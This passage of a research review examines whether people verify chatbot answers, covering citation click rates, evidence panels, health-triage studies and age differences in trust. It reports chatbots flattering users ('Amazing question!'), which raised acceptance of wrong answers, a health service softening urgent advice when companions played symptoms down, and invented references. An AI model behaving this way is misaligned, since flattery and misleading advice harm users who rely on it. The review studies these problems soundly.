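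In about a third of the 1,497 errors they analysed, the chatbot had found a page on the right subject that gave different details, and had accurately repeated them. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors come from India. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, while English-language maritime reports gave 10% to 12%, and the chatbot used the higher figure. A reader who opened the cited page would find the same number there and feel reassured. Opening the link is best at exposing cases where the chatbot misread the correct source, but these made up only 3.3% of the errors.

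The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it disagreed with the BBC article behind the question, so some of these answers may have been defensible. But a cited page can still support an answer that is wrong for the person asking, for example if the page gives a benefit rule from last year or from another part of the UK.

Some readers can't use the cited page even if it is good. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language news outlet. A Hindi speaker who doesn't read English couldn't practically use those links to check the answers.

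Whether the source is sound is a separate question, and Ouyang and Narechania's scores suggest that reputation is a poor way to judge it compared with reading the source. They rated 1,517 references from the nine chatbots on how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective they were. Out of 20, ChatGPT and Claude averaged 15.48, and the Chinese chatbot Hunyuan-TurboS averaged 11.65.

References from Qwen, another Chinese chatbot, scored second highest for authority and lowest for relevance. A reader who judged them by the name of the website would have been impressed by sources that often had little to do with the question. One researcher did most of the scoring, and the rankings are dated because newer models have replaced many of those tested. The mismatch between authority and relevance is more likely to last, because a respected organisation can publish a page that doesn't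 answer the reader's question.

### Changing one's mind

When Theta was wrong, 37.0% of people who opened a source gave the right answer, compared with 24.2% of people who had sources but didn't open any and 19.5% of people who had no sources. People who opened a source still agreed with the wrong answer 63% of the time. They may have missed the relevant passage or opened one of the less useful links.

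The benefit of opening a source is also uncertain, because participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful people who would have done better anyway. However, 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when the sources contradicted it. One explained, "I trusted the information in the links more than I trusted Theta's answer."

A bad citation doesn't seem to make people much warier of later answers. Ding and colleagues found no drop in trust after participants inspected a random citation. In Li and Aral's experiment, people whose first answer contained an invalid reference trusted the remaining answers about as much as everyone else, though most of them probably never noticed it.

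### The chain in numbers

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the losses compound. Suppose readers open a page for 12% of wrong answers, and in half of those cases they spot the mismatch and reject the answer. They would catch 6% of wrong answers this way.

That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every cited page contradicts the wrong answer it accompanies. The table shows the results without this assumption, and then with two improvements. The 12% is ChatGPT's click rate, treated here as a share of answers, and the one-in-three figure comes from the news audit. The other numbers are illustrative.

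| Scenario | Readers who see the evidence | Evidence that contradicts the error | Readers who then reject the answer | Wrong answers caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every page exposes the error | 12% | 100% | 50% | 6% |
| One page in three backs the error | 12% | 67% | 50% | 4% |
| Same pages, but twice as many readers open one | 24% | 67% | 50% | 8% |
| Same pages, with the key passage next to the claim | 60% | 67% | 50% | 20% |

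Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the lower figures are realistic. When a wrong answer had sources, their participants opened one 25% of the time. Opening a source was associated with an improvement of 13 to 18 percentage points, depending on the comparison group. Multiplying these figures gives about three or four wrong answers corrected in every hundred, even though the sources were good.

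Overall, when sources were available, people correctly answered about eight more of every hundred questions that the chatbot had answered wrongly. Opening the sources may therefore not explain the whole benefit, although the comparison is rough because people chose whether to click.

Checking by citation also takes more time per error caught when errors are rare. If a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, 1,000 answers contain 20 errors. Opening sources for 12% of the answers means checking 120 answers to catch, on the generous assumption, 1.2 errors. Participants who opened a source spent about a minute longer on the question, so catching each error would take about 100 extra minutes. Links, like other checks, are therefore worth the time mainly when a mistake would have serious consequences.

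The confidence that citations add can cancel out the benefit of checking them. Suppose people accept 80 of 100 wrong answers without citations, and 85 when citations are present but unopened. If opening the links then leads people to reject five of those 85, they accept 80, the same number as without citations. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, citations clearly helped on balance, but the sources were accurate and people opened them fairly often. With weaker sources and fewer clicks, citations could do more harm than good.

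### Putting the evidence beside the claim

If few people open links, chatbots could show the evidence alongside the answer. An unplanned feature of Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that this could help. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half.

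People agreed with the self-contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time and with the consistent ones 83.3% of the time, a difference as large as the effect of adding sources. They could see the contradictions without opening anything. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, so the three questions that had them may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that breaks a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the source documents. When the user clicks a claim, the matching evidence appears in a side panel. Relevant claims that the answer left out appear there too, in red.

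The researchers tested PaperTrail on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, who edited AI-written texts about four papers on Mars exploration. Each person did one task with PaperTrail and another with a more ordinary interface, in which clicking a sentence brought up the source passage. The researchers were therefore comparing finer citations with coarser ones.

PaperTrail lowered trust in the chatbot from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7 but did not significantly change reliance. Participants edited the AI's text about as much with PaperTrail as without it (0.75 and 0.73, where 1 means no edits). They also rated PaperTrail as less usable. Over half of them mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow. "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint," one wrote. Another found the screen cluttered on a small laptop.

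Here again, trust fell while behaviour stayed much the same. But the experiment measured reliance crudely, by counting how many words people changed and ignoring whether the changes fixed anything. Someone who checked every claim, found them all correct and edited nothing would count as relying completely. The experiment therefore can't show whether PaperTrail helped people tell good claims from bad ones. Still, if trained researchers found PaperTrail too much work, a similar display is unlikely to suit someone who wants a quick answer about a parking fine.

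The interface also depends on software to identify the claims, and the software misses some. In tests on two sets of scientific texts, it found 62% and 88% of the claims in the reference lists of claims. Those lists were imperfect, so the figures are rough. A reader who sees no warning beside a sentence may assume that the software has checked it, even if it missed the claim.

In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) report better results from a simpler display. Their chatbot answers questions about data on visits to an online shop. Hovering over a figure such as "31.3%" opens a small panel that lists the steps and numbers behind it. In two experiments with 90 people each, participants rated the accuracy of ten statements on a scale from −3 to +3. Some saw only the statements, some also saw the code behind them, and some saw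 the panel.

| Statements | No evidence | Code | Cited evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1: all ten correct | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Experiment 2: the six correct ones | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Experiment 2: the four incorrect ones | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People rated the incorrect statements slightly higher than the correct ones when they saw no evidence, but nearly five points lower when they saw the panel. No other citation design here helped people tell correct statements from incorrect ones as well.

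But the experiment made this separation much easier than it would be at home. The panel was already open, so participants didn't have to decide to look. The interface also marked each incorrect claim in red and highlighted the conflicting number, so participants could have done well by noticing the colour alone. Law and colleagues did not include a group that saw the evidence without the red marks, so it's impossible to tell how much each contributed. All the participants did work related to data analysis, and none was over 64. They also rated statements without having to act on them, so the experiment measured perceived accuracy but didn't test reliance.

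In the first experiment, code raised ratings almost as much as the panel did, even though 17 of the 30 people who saw it had little or no programming experience. They could make some sense of it from the comments and printed results, but much of the increase probably came from seeing that evidence existed. In the second experiment, people with code rated the incorrect statements close to neutral on average, and one concluded that the facts "mostly matched the code outputs".

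For everyday chatbots, a reasonable compromise would be to show one short passage from the source next to each important claim, with the full page a click away. Most readers would then see some evidence without looking for it, and the screen would stay fairly clear. Seven of the nine chatbots that Ouyang and Narechania compared already showed previews when the user hovered over a reference, but phones have no mouse pointer. Kim and colleagues also suggest placing sources above the explanation, because a good explanation may make people less inclined to open the sources.

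A passage that the chatbot selects can still mislead. It may leave out the sentence that contradicts the answer, or come from an outdated page. Automatic marking likewise works only when the checking software is right. In Law and colleagues' second experiment, the software marked all four errors in red, and the correct claims, marked in blue, got an average rating of 2.79. If the software had marked a false claim in blue, people would probably have believed it more than if they had seen no evidence.

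## Who checks an answer, and what prompts them

Evidence beside a claim helps only the people who read it. Some people may have a fixed habit of checking every answer or none, while others check only when they doubt an answer.

People who doubt wrong answers more often than right ones will also check wrong answers more often. People who check out of habit will check both equally often, but so will people who are just as likely to doubt a right answer as a wrong one. To tell these two groups apart, researchers also need to see whether the same person checks some answers and skips others.

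### Six questions and a browsing log

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions. The chatbot's answer to each question was already on the screen, and it was wrong half the time. One question asked which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot answered the Anopheles mosquito. Participants could send the chatbot further messages, press a button that opened Google results, or go anywhere else online. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

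Eighty-two people opened at least one ordinary web page (not a chatbot or an AI summary) on every question, 63 never opened one, and only 54 did so on some questions but not others. The published model implies that differences between people account for about 90% of the variation its predictors did not explain, and differences between questions for almost none of it.

Whether the chatbot was right did not predict whether people checked its answer. But this result rests mainly on the 54 people who checked some answers and not others, because those who always or never checked can't show a difference. The published figures are compatible with a wrong answer raising a person's odds of checking by about 60% or lowering them by about 40%.

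Doubt seemed to prompt some checking. People were more likely to open an ordinary page when they rated the question as hard for the chatbot. But they gave that rating after answering, so a page that contradicted the chatbot may have caused the doubt. Evidently, they did not doubt the wrong answers often enough for it to show in the log.

More participants said they checked selectively than actually did. In written comments, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong, but only 54 opened ordinary web pages selectively. Some of the difference may come from people who used only other AI tools to check, or who searched in a separate window that the extension missed.

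The evidence therefore favours habit, but the six questions had equally low stakes. Someone who can't tell which answers are doubtful might sensibly check all of them or none, which would look much like habit. Researchers could distinguish habit from a sensible policy by recording how often the same people check answers to trivial and serious questions.

The share of people who never check is probably higher at home than in the study. Most people dropped out when they learned about the extension, and the researchers excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. The search button also encouraged people to check.

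### Does trust stop people checking?

Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of who checked. Someone whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about one fifteenth of the average person's odds of opening an ordinary page. More trusting people were also more likely to ask the chatbot follow-up questions.

Yazan and colleagues call this "prior trust", but participants rated it after the task. By then, those who had checked might have found pages that contradicted the chatbot, so their low trust may have been a result of checking rather than the reason for it.

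Interviews in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* show that checking can raise or lower trust. A postgraduate trusted ChatGPT less after looking up its references and finding that they did not exist, while an undergraduate trusted it more after checking its output and finding it "accurate or close enough".

Yazan and colleagues logged behaviour and measured trust with four questions, so the link they found between trust and checking is better evidence than the lack of a link in Pyae's survey. It still can't show that making people less trusting would make them check answers.

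### Where people looked, and whether it helped

Every answer from the chatbot included working links, but only 1% of the ordinary pages participants opened were ones it had linked to. Participants preferred to run their own searches. Low click rates on citations may therefore understate how much people check, at least when a search button is nearby.

Opening more ordinary web pages was not associated with higher accuracy. This may be because the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer to each question, so participants who searched could easily find a page that agreed with it. Many participants said they relied on agreement between sources, which could have reinforced the mistake.

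Searching can also mislead people on other subjects. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which searching online about false or misleading news articles raised the probability of rating them as true by 18% to 22%.

People who opened more AI sources, such as a second chatbot or a search engine's AI summary, were more accurate overall. The researchers suggest that checking with other AI tools could be an alternative to web search. However, participants were no more accurate than usual on questions where they opened more AI pages than usual. The link came from differences between people, and those who consult several AI tools may be better at this kind of task.

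The link was also clear only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, which is when a second opinion is most needed, opening more AI sources made no detectable difference. The extension recorded only which pages people visited, so the other AI tools' answers are unknown.

People were slightly more accurate on a question when they sent the original chatbot more messages than usual. The researchers had sampled the chatbot's replies until they got a wrong one, so asking again may sometimes have produced the right answer.

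### A warmer chatbot

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm chatbot's answers contained the same information but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a friendly offer to continue.

Warmth multiplied the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer by about 2.1 (p = 0.030) and with a right answer by about 1.9 (p = 0.057). Because the effects were so similar, warmth probably made people readier to accept any answer, which signal detection theory calls a more lenient criterion. Yazan and colleagues stress the effect on wrong answers because the effect on right answers narrowly missed significance. The effect across all answers was not significant either (p = 0.077), so the finding needs replicating.

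The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on how often people checked its answers. Only seven people mentioned its manner when explaining their decisions, and four of them counted it against the chatbot. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

### Knowing the subject and knowing the machine

The table shows how the odds of a correct final answer changed with each characteristic. For warmth, it compares the two chatbots, and for the other characteristics it compares people or ratings one standard deviation apart. The multipliers come from the published statistical models.

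| Characteristic | Assigned at random? | Odds when the chatbot was right | Odds when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in chatbots | No | × 1.7 | × 0.7 |
| Familiarity with the topic | No | × 1.4 | × 0.6 |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | No | × 0.2 | × 2.5 |
| Chatbot literacy | No | × 0.9 (not significant) | × 1.5 |
| Warm chatbot | Yes | × 1.9 (not significant) | × 0.7 (not significant) |

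Only the chatbot's style and the correctness of its answers were randomized, so the first four rows are correlations. Trust and familiarity were associated with better results when the chatbot was right and worse results when it was wrong, while doubt about the chatbot had the opposite pattern. All three seem to reflect how readily people accept an answer.

Participants who were more familiar with a topic were worse at catching errors. Even they were far from expert, since participants rated their familiarity at only about 2 out of 7 on average, and they may have known just enough for a wrong answer to sound right. For example, many people have heard that mosquitoes cause more human deaths than any other animal, which makes the mosquito a tempting answer to the man-eater question. Participants did fairly well on that question, though, so it only illustrates how familiarity could mislead.

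People without expertise in a subject have no good way to decide which answers to check, and a vague sense of knowing the subject can keep them from feeling the doubt that would have prompted a check. Real expertise can have a different effect, as it did for the people trained in entomology in Nourani and colleagues' experiment.

Chatbot literacy was the only characteristic associated with better results on wrong answers without clearly worse results on right ones. More literate people therefore seem better at telling the two apart. Literacy did not predict who checked, so Yazan and colleagues suggest that it helps people judge what they find.

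However, they measured literacy by asking people how well they knew seven terms, including "token", "transformer" and "hallucination". Knowing what a transformer is doesn't help someone answer a question about plant species. Familiarity with the terms may instead reflect more education or research experience, and the models did not adjust for education. Teaching people AI vocabulary might therefore do little to help them catch errors.

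*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* surveyed 115 Edinburgh students aged 18 to 35 and also found lower trust among those who said they understood how language models work. They rated their trust in ChatGPT at 3.06 out of 5, compared with 3.35 among the rest, a difference that barely reached significance (p = 0.049). Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than the others (3.43 against 2.85), while familiarity with language models made no difference. The survey did not test whether students could spot a wrong answer, so the students who reported understanding may have been more cautious without being better at spotting errors.

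In Yazan and colleagues' sample, frequent users were both more literate about chatbots and more trusting of them. When the chatbot was wrong, literacy was associated with better results and trust with worse ones, so how often someone uses a chatbot is a poor guide to whether they will catch its mistakes.

### Checking health answers

In one survey, few people said they had checked a chatbot's answers, even about their health. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 online workers, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 12 said they had cross-checked what the chatbot told them, and 30 said they had followed its advice. With a sample this small, the true share who cross-checked could plausibly be anywhere between 11% and 30%.

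Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. This could mean that people were careless with chatbots, or that many ignored the advice and so had no need to check it. The survey's summary figures don't show how many people followed advice without checking it, which would be the most useful number. People who did check information from the internet preferred to do so with a health professional.

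Low rates of checking also appear outside health. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users regularly verified AI-generated content. Access to AI may itself discourage checking. Yazan and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which people who answered medical questions with an AI's help looked things up less and were less accurate than people without it.

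### Does a capable model make its users capable?

A user who rarely checks might still do well if the chatbot has enough medical knowledge. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. They reported the results in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose one of five actions from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home,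 mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The comparison group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

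Information was lost in both directions between participants and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because participants left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

Participants then struggled to pick out the correct suggestions. The models offered 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than choosing from the models' suggestions at random.

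Small differences in wording also mattered. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces GPT-4o's replies to two people with very similar accounts of the headache. One suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room, while the other recommended emergency care for a possible brain haemorrhage or meningitis. Each user saw only one reply, so neither could notice the contradiction.

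One participant held back some information about the symptoms and later used it to check the conditions that the model suggested. Others seem to have judged by tone, and one justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The experiment used invented cases, so participants did not feel the pain or fear that might make a real patient describe symptoms more fully, or less clearly. The models are also two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them would do better.

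A larger trial could help answer that. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people and compared AI assistance with ordinary internet search. The AI was DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, according to Veeva's listing of the trial. The trial ended in July 2025, but no results appear to be public.

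Other recent work has tested newer models without human users. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes how Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. In more than half of the emergencies, the service recommended a medical evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department. When the description included family or friends playing down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care.

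That failure rate may partly reflect the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five leading models on 17 scenarios and found that changing the required answer format could move a model's score on a single case from 0% to 100%. Tests without human participants can also miss the problems that Bean and colleagues found. When they replaced their participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

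There is also little evidence on what patients actually do. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that research on chatbots for checking symptoms rests largely on what people say they would do. No published experiment appears to have repeated Bean and colleagues' test on the public with the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains.

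### When never checking is sensible

Checking a chatbot's answer isn't worth the time if the chatbot is usually right and little is at stake. Even the people who never checked in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, where half the chatbot's answers were wrong, may have chosen reasonably. The bonus for a right answer was 10p, so a check that always worked would have earned 5p on average. At the study's pay rate of £12.50 an hour, that is the pay for about 14 seconds.

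Some people also say they become more careful when an answer matters. About 11% of Ryser and colleagues' respondents described adjusting their trust this way. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," but put the figure at 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. If these respondents do what they say, skipping checks on trivial questions does them little harm.

But people may judge how serious a question is from the chatbot's answer. Someone with a brain haemorrhage who reads that they probably have a tension headache will think little is at stake and see no reason to check. The wrong answer can therefore remove the worry that would have led the user to question it. The user may have prompted that answer by describing the symptoms as minor.

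A question that looks harmless can also have serious consequences, depending on what the person does with the answer. Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* describes a 60-year-old who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He had read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, and he ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He developed hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital, with a bromide level more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He had studied nutrition at college and saw the diet as an experiment, so ChatGPT was not the only cause.

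Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question in October 2026, and none repeated the mistake. He is now concerned about what their answers leave out. Looking up each statement in an answer won't reveal a missing warning, so a user may need to ask a pharmacist or doctor the original question, even if everything the chatbot wrote is true.

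## Age: what differs and what does not

The man who replaced his table salt with bromide was 60. Cases like his fit a common belief that older people trust chatbots too much. That belief combines two claims, that older people trust chatbots more than younger people do and that they trust them more than is warranted. Surveys can test the first claim. To test the second, researchers need to give people of different ages right and wrong answers and record which ones they accept, and very few have done so.

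### Five things that "age" can mean

A 75-year-old and a 25-year-old differ in at least five ways that could affect how they treat a chatbot's answer.

| What differs | How it might affect reliance | A comparison that would help isolate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years lived | More knowledge to test an answer against | The same people on subjects they know well and subjects new to them |
| Generation | Habits formed with earlier sources, such as newspapers and family doctors | People aged 70 today and people aged 70 in 20 years |
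| Experience with chatbots | More or less practice in spotting errors | Older regular users and younger beginners |
| Memory and attention | More effort to follow a long answer and compare it with another source | People of the same age with different test scores |
| Health needs | More questions where a mistake does harm, but often more contact with doctors | People of the same age in good and poor health |

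These can have opposite effects in the same person. Ko, Nanayakkara and Huff (2025), in *We need to avail ourselves of [GenAI] to enhance knowledge distribution*, had 12 people aged 75 or older spend an hour with a chatbot that taught them about AI. One, a retired eye doctor, asked it about dry eyes and judged that it "gave all of the answers that I would have given to a patient". He could assess that answer better than almost any 25-year-old, but he might have been less able than a younger person to assess an answer about voice cloning.

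### Who uses chatbots

Most older Americans don't use chatbots at all. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026. A companion page, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), gives the results by age group. In the table, the rows about users are approximate because they come from dividing one published percentage by another.

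| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ever use a chatbot | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use one daily | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Use one for medical advice | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| Medical advice, as a share of users | 41% | 41% | 40% | 48% |
| Emotional support, as a share of users | 30% | 21% | 10% | 9% |
| Read AI summaries in search results | 72% | 68% | 59% | 38% |

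Older people are less likely to use a chatbot, but those who do are at least as likely as younger users to ask it about their health (48% versus 41%). That gap could easily be due to chance, because few people over 65 use chatbots. Older users are much less likely than younger ones to use a chatbot for emotional support.

About a quarter of chatbot users over 65 said they were extremely or very confident in using chatbots, compared with nearly half of those under 30.

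More people over 65 read AI summaries in search results than use chatbots, and another 14% weren't sure whether they had read one. So some people who avoid chatbots are still reading AI answers. Someone who distrusts chatbots may still trust an AI-written paragraph at the top of a search page.

In Pew surveys, chatbot use among people over 65 rose from 12% in the summer of 2024 to 23% in February 2026. Pew changed the wording of the question between the two surveys, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. But getting a year and a half older can't explain a near doubling, which means that something other than age kept many of them from using chatbots in 2024 and has since changed.

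In Pew's survey, similar shares of people over 65 (15%) and under 30 (14%) expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years. The younger group was more likely to expect a negative effect (48% against 35%), and the older group was more often unsure (21% against 8%). Pew did not ask how much people trusted chatbots' answers.

Estimates of use also depend heavily on what counts as AI. AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, has published some of the most widely quoted figures. Its *Technology adoption continues as older adults integrate tech into daily life* gives the share of older Americans using generative AI as 9% in 2023 and 18% in 2024. An AARP announcement (2025) reports a rise from 18% to 30% in 2025, but calls this "AI usage". AARP's page about the 2025 survey reports that 19% of over-50s used platforms such as ChatGPT or Copilot, while 59% had no interest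 in them. AgeTech Collaborative's *The tech habits defining adults 50 plus in 2026* (2026) puts the use of generative AI apps at 15%.

The rise from 9% to 30% therefore shows that use is growing quickly, but 30% overestimates the share of over-50s who were using chatbots in 2025. Use also differs by age within this group. In a separate AARP survey in January 2025, 47% of people in their fifties knew about and used AI and chatbots, compared with 25% of people over 70.

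### Distrust among people over 50

In an early 2024 poll of 3,379 Americans aged 50 to 101, 74% said they would have very little or no trust in health information generated by AI (University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, *Most older adults don’t trust AI-generated health information*). This is the figure that most directly contradicts the common belief.

A year later, the same polling programme asked 2,883 people aged 50 to 97 about AI-generated information in general, and 46% had very little or no trust in it (National Poll on Healthy Aging, *How Older Adults Use and Think About AI*, 2025). Trust may have grown in that year, but the second question did not mention health, so the two figures can't show by how much.

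Both polls are out of date, since chatbots have become more accurate and many more people over 50 have tried one. The 2025 poll is still useful because it separates users from non-users. Among people who had used AI, 70% had at least some trust in its information, compared with 34% of those who hadn't. All of them were over 50, so a difference between young and old can't explain the 36-point gap. However, the poll counted Alexa and Siri as AI, so many of these "users" had never used a chatbot.

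KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, found an even wider gap in a poll of 1,343 adults of all ages. Of those who had asked AI about their physical health in the past year, 69% trusted it to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. As with the surveys of heavy users, the gap doesn't show whether use or trust came first.

However, the 74% may include many people who trust chatbots too little and would miss out on a good explanation of a test result.

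### The British survey that points the other way

Enock and Margetts found slightly higher trust among older people. They surveyed 2,002 UK adults aged 19 to 93 in December 2025. Each person rated their trust in information from chatbots on two of six topics, so about 640 people answered for each topic. They estimated how the odds of trusting a chatbot at least somewhat changed with age and with regular use (at least once a week), adjusting for gender, education and political views.

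| Topic | Odds for each extra decade of age (95% interval) | Odds for regular users compared with others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health | × 1.14 (1.02–1.28) | × 3.64 |
| Legal matters | × 1.13 (1.00–1.28) | × 4.54 |
| Elections | × 1.12 (1.00–1.26) | × 3.27 |
| Public services | × 1.10 (0.97–1.24) | × 3.39 |
| Climate change | × 1.08 (0.96–1.22) | × 4.17 |
| Personal relationships | × 0.91 (0.81–1.03) | × 3.52 |

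Only the first three age effects are statistically significant, and barely. None would pass the stricter threshold researchers often use when running six tests at once. Still, trust rose with age on five of the six topics, so there may well be a small effect.

Age has a small link with trust in chatbots about health, with the odds of trusting them multiplied by 1.14 for each additional decade of age. If 60% of 30-year-olds trusted them, about 72% of otherwise similar 70-year-olds would. Regular use has a much stronger link with trust. Two people would need to be nearly 100 years apart in age to differ as much in trust as a regular user and an occasional one.

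These results can fit with the widespread distrust among older Americans, because Enock and Margetts compared people with similar levels of use. In a hypothetical example, 80 of 100 younger people and 40 of 100 older people use chatbots regularly. Among regular users, 80% of the younger people and 85% of the older people trust chatbots. Among everyone else, the figures are 50% and 55%. Older people are then more trusting than younger people with similar habits, but only 67 of the 100 older people trust chatbots, compared with 74 of the 100 younger people, because fewer older people are regular users.

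Comparing people with similar habits can also mislead. If only the keenest older people become regular users, while nearly everyone under 30 does, the older users will be more trusting because they are keener, and the difference will look like an effect of age. This is more likely here because everyone came from an online panel, 93% had used a chatbot and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. A 75-year-old who fills in online surveys for money is probably more comfortable with technology than most people of that age.

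A single survey can't separate age from generation. If today's 70-year-olds trust chatbots slightly more than 30-year-olds do, it could be because people become more trusting as they age, or because people born in the 1950s grew up trusting published information. Researchers would need to repeat the survey for decades to tell which.

### Experiments that compare younger and older people

Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa (2005), in *Age differences in trust and reliance of a medication management system*, tested younger and older people with a simulated aid for managing medicines that sometimes made mistakes. Older participants trusted the aid more and had less confidence in themselves, although they adjusted their trust to its reliability much as younger people did. In a second experiment, they relied on it more and were worse at noticing its failures (lower sensitivity, in signal detection terms).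 This is a more serious problem than a readiness to accept advice.

Two later studies are less worrying. In *Understanding the Effect of Workload on Automation Use for Younger and Older Adults* (2011), McBride, Rogers and Fisk gave both age groups an aid that was right 70% of the time and a second task to keep them busy. Both groups could double-check the aid. Younger people followed it more when their workload was heavier, even when this hurt their performance. Older people followed it at a fairly high rate regardless of workload. The extra work therefore didn't increase older people's reliance on the aid more than younger people's, though one might have expected it to, since complacency appears mainly when people are busy.

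In *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics* (2012), Pak, Fink and colleagues had people answer questions about diabetes with no aid, a plain aid or one with a humanlike character. The character raised trust mainly among younger participants, though it affected how much both younger and older participants depended on the aid. The trust result is the opposite of what one would expect if older people were more easily persuaded to trust a friendly machine.

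These studies also show why generation matters. A 70-year-old in 2005 was born around 1935 and may have spent most of a career without a computer, while a 70-year-old today was born around 1956 and may well have used one at work for 25 years. The older participants' lower confidence in 2005 could have come from unfamiliarity with computers, in which case it would be weak evidence about 70-year-olds today.

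In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) tested 56 Japanese students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83. Each person judged two moral dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the first, pulling a switch would divert it towards one person instead. In the second, pushing a man off a footbridge would stop it. Participants then watched a recording of ChatGPT's interface producing an argument against their decision, read the argument aloud, and judged the dilemma again.

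| | Aged 19–28 | Aged 65–83 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had used a model such as ChatGPT before | 84% | 12% |
| Reversed their judgement about the switch | 23% | 39% |
| Reversed their judgement about the footbridge | 32% | 41% |

The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted AI, though their experience differed greatly. Older people reversed their judgements more often, but the difference across the two dilemmas narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08). Their ratings shifted significantly further in the switch dilemma, but not in the footbridge dilemma.

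Neither trust in AI nor earlier use of a chatbot predicted who would change their mind. General trust was again a poor guide to behaviour, but participants rated their trust only after the task, when ChatGPT had already argued with them twice. People were more likely to change their mind if they had found the dilemma difficult and, in the switch dilemma, if they had been less sure of their first judgement.

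The dilemmas in this experiment have no right answer, so changing one's mind was not overreliance. A person who gives up a view after hearing a good argument may be thinking well. The experiment also had no group that judged the dilemmas twice without seeing an argument, or that heard the same argument from a person. Some reversals could have been ordinary wavering, or politeness towards the experimenter, who reminded each participant of their first answer before showing the objection.

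The experiment can't cleanly separate age from experience either. Only nine of the younger participants, who were students, had never used a chatbot, and only nine of the older participants had used one. Tamura and colleagues adjusted for experience statistically, but with so few exceptions the adjustment can do little to separate the two.

Young people can also be persuaded by a chatbot's arguments. Psychology students in Jones and colleagues' study sided with a chatbot that had been consistently wrong, but nobody has given the same questions to a group of 70-year-olds.

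### Memory and attention

Tamura and colleagues also gave every participant a standard intelligence test, which let them compare people of similar age but different abilities. Among the older participants, those who reversed their judgement about the footbridge scored lower on nine of the ten parts of the test than those who kept theirs. The researchers found no such difference for the switch dilemma, or among the students for either dilemma.

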